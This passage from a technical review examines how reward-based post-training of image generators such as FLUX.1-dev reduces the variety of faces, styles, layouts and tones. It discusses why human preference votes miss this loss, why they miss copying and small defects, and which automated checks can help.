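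*DiverseGRPO* (2025) gives the same explanation for collapse during training. When the reward depends on one picture at a time, kinds of picture with a higher average reward become more common at every step, until only the highest-scoring kind is left. A KL penalty of strength β should prevent total collapse. In theory, if two styles were equally common in the base model, the favoured one ends up 2.7 times as common as the other when their rewards differ by β, and 148 times as common when they differ by 5β.

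To measure the loss, Chen and colleagues wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, painting styles, layouts and tones. They use a separate measure for each:

- **Face similarity** is the average cosine similarity between every pair of faces, computed on features from a face-recognition network. Lower means more varied.
- **Style coverage** matches each generated picture to the real painting with the most similar style. It uses the number of different paintings matched to estimate how much of the collection the generator covers, relative to a set of real paintings.
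- **Layout spread** compares where objects appear in pictures from the same prompt. If two pictures each show one boat, and the overlap of the boxes around the boats is 60% of the area they jointly cover, the spread is 0.4.
- **Tonal spread** adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures. It is zero if every picture has the same tone.

The table shows FLUX.1-dev before and after training on HPSv2.1. DanceGRPO is a close relative of Flow-GRPO, and D²-Align is the researchers' own method.

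| Training method | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised HPSv2.1 scores most also reduced variety on all four measures, and Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by three-quarters. But only layout spread compares pictures from the same prompt. The other three measures also fall when a generator ignores a request for Cubism or dim light, which a voter who reads the prompt could notice in a single picture. Flow-GRPO also lowered the GenEval score from 0.663 to 0.517, so the generator had also become worse at following prompts.

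D²-Align learns a correction to the reward model's representation of the prompt before training the generator. It trained the generator for 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and its HPSv2.1 score rose less than theirs. Milder optimisation may explain part of its advantage, but it can't easily explain why its images ended up more varied than the base model's on every measure.

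### People can see the loss when they see sets

Chen and colleagues also showed 20 people sets of pictures from all five generators and asked which best reflected the requested variety without repetition. For tone, the base model received 26.7% of the votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. People therefore noticed the collapse when they saw sets of pictures and were asked about variety.

In *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), voters compared up to four portraits per model and answered separate questions about quality and about gender and ethnic bias. DALL-E 3 ranked first of five models on bias and last on quality, while FLUX.1-dev ranked first on quality and fourth on bias. The study had only 459 comparisons, but FLUX.1-dev led DALL-E 3 by 308 points on quality, so at least that difference is probably real.

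People judge the variety of a set of images better when asked about a specific attribute. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare sets of eight pictures whose variety the researchers had controlled. The experts gave the expected answer 26.7% of the time when they weren't told which attribute to consider. Naming the attribute, such as the colour of apples, raised this to 53.3%, and asking them to count the different colours first raised it to 77.9%.

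The first figure may be low because people noticed a different kind of variety from the one the researchers had in mind. The low figure is still a problem for studies such as *It's Never Too Late* (2026), which asks "which grid of images has higher variety?" and lets each person decide what counts as variety.

### Copied pictures and small defects

A preference vote doesn't test whether a generator has copied a training image. The voter hasn't seen the millions of images in the training set, and a copied photograph may well win because it has natural light and correct hands. Showing voters a grid of generated images helps only if the same copy appears more than once. Post-training could make copying more common if a memorised picture scores highly.

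Voters can miss small defects even when they are visible. Suppose 20% of a post-trained model's pictures and 10% of the base model's have a malformed hand. Suppose also that people choose the post-trained model's picture 55% of the time when they see no defect in either, and always reject a picture if it is the only one in which they see a defect. Careful viewers would choose the post-trained model 49% of the time. Viewers who notice only a third of the defects would choose it 53% of the time, so hurried voting would reverse the result.

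Removing defective pictures before the vote hides the problem completely. In *CSFlow* (2026), people checked each picture for faults such as merged objects, and only pairs with two correct pictures went on to the preference vote. This is a sensible way to study texture and colour, the paper's aim, but in the example above the same filter would give the post-trained model a win rate of 55%. A study that filters pictures should also report how many it removed from each model.

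### Automated checks for what voters miss

Automated checks can cover much of this, because a program can compare thousands of pictures and inspect every one at full size.

| What a vote can miss | Automated check | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards attractive faces | Predicted attractiveness, age and gender, compared with the base model | The predictor has learned its own annotators' tastes |
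| Loss of variety | Distances between pictures from the same prompt | Noise and broken pictures also increase the distances |
| Copying | Search for the most similar training images | It requires access to the training set and can miss partial copies |
| Small defects | A detector or checklist applied to each picture | It finds only the faults it was built to find |

Researchers can plot image variety alongside the reward during training. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) did this for DPO, measuring variety by the perceptual distances between images from the same prompt and the variance of their DINO features. Ordinary DPO kept less variety than the paper's own method, and the difference grew as training continued, so a check early in the run would have understated the gap.

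These measures are still rough substitutes for human judgement. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the Vendi score, with well-chosen features, matched people's judgements of which set was more varied only about 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 80% when the models differed more, so the score is better at detecting a collapse in variety than a slight loss of it.

FID can also detect lost variety, but the result depends on the reference images. If these are celebrity portraits, a drift towards glamorous faces could improve a generator's FID. Copying also improves FID, and it could improve Chen and colleagues' style coverage, because a generator that copied many different paintings would match many of them. Evaluations that use either kind of measure therefore need to include a search for copies.

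### Is a shared taste an error?

People are entitled to like attractive faces and polished pictures. If nearly everyone prefers a certain look, a generator that produces it gives people what they want, and a researcher who calls that preference a bias may only be objecting to people's taste.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that a majority's taste should not override what an individual user asked for. They rewrote 300 captions to request qualities that people usually avoid, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or negative emotions. They then gave reward models each rewritten caption and had them choose between a picture made from it and one made from the original. CLIP picked the better match 91.3% of the time, PickScore 85.1%, HPSv2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 38.1%. A vision-language model judged which picture was the better match, and its verdicts agreed well with people's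 (a kappa of 0.80).

HPSv3 beat PickScore on every ordinary test of human choices described earlier, so a reward model can become better at predicting typical votes while becoming worse at recognising an unusual request. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to how HPSv3's developers selected the data. Screening annotators against professional artists and training only on pairs with high agreement removes noise but also minority tastes. Other reward models showed a similar bias when they misjudged pictures of Southeast Asian subjects.

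The appeal to shared taste fails when the user has stated a wish. Someone who asks for an unattractive or angry face and gets a pretty, smiling one has not received what they wanted, however many voters like the result. The appeal is much stronger for an open prompt such as "a photo of a face", where a look that most people like is a reasonable default. Voters can legitimately choose the more attractive face when asked about aesthetic preference, but doing so is a mistake when they are asked which picture has higher fidelity.

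A reasonable default style can still be nobody's favourite. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) argues that merging the tastes of someone who loves fashion photography and someone who loves minimalist drawings satisfies neither. Suppose each person scores their own favourite style 3, the other's favourite 0 and a glossy compromise 2. The compromise averages 2 and each favourite averages 1.5, so training on pooled scores favours the compromise. This does little harm if both users can still get their favourite style by asking for it, but a generator that has collapsed onto the compromise may no longer be able to produce it.

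Longer viewing could help separate preference from error. Researchers could show some people each pair for three seconds and give others a minute with zoom. If the post-trained model's win rate fell from 60% to 55%, part of its advantage would have come from faults that people missed or a first impression that faded. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 1,500 independent votes in each group. If the win rate stayed at 60%, the preference would look more settled. Mannering and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the survey tended to show less attractiveness bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant, and people who choose to work slowly may differ in other ways.

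A user who enjoys a model's first glossy portrait may tire of the same face by the twentieth, which a comparison of one pair of images can't show, however long the user looks. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign people the base model or the post-trained model for two weeks of their own work, swap the models for another two weeks, and then let each person choose which to keep. If most people still kept the post-trained model after seeing how little its pictures varied, it would be hard to call their preference a mistake.
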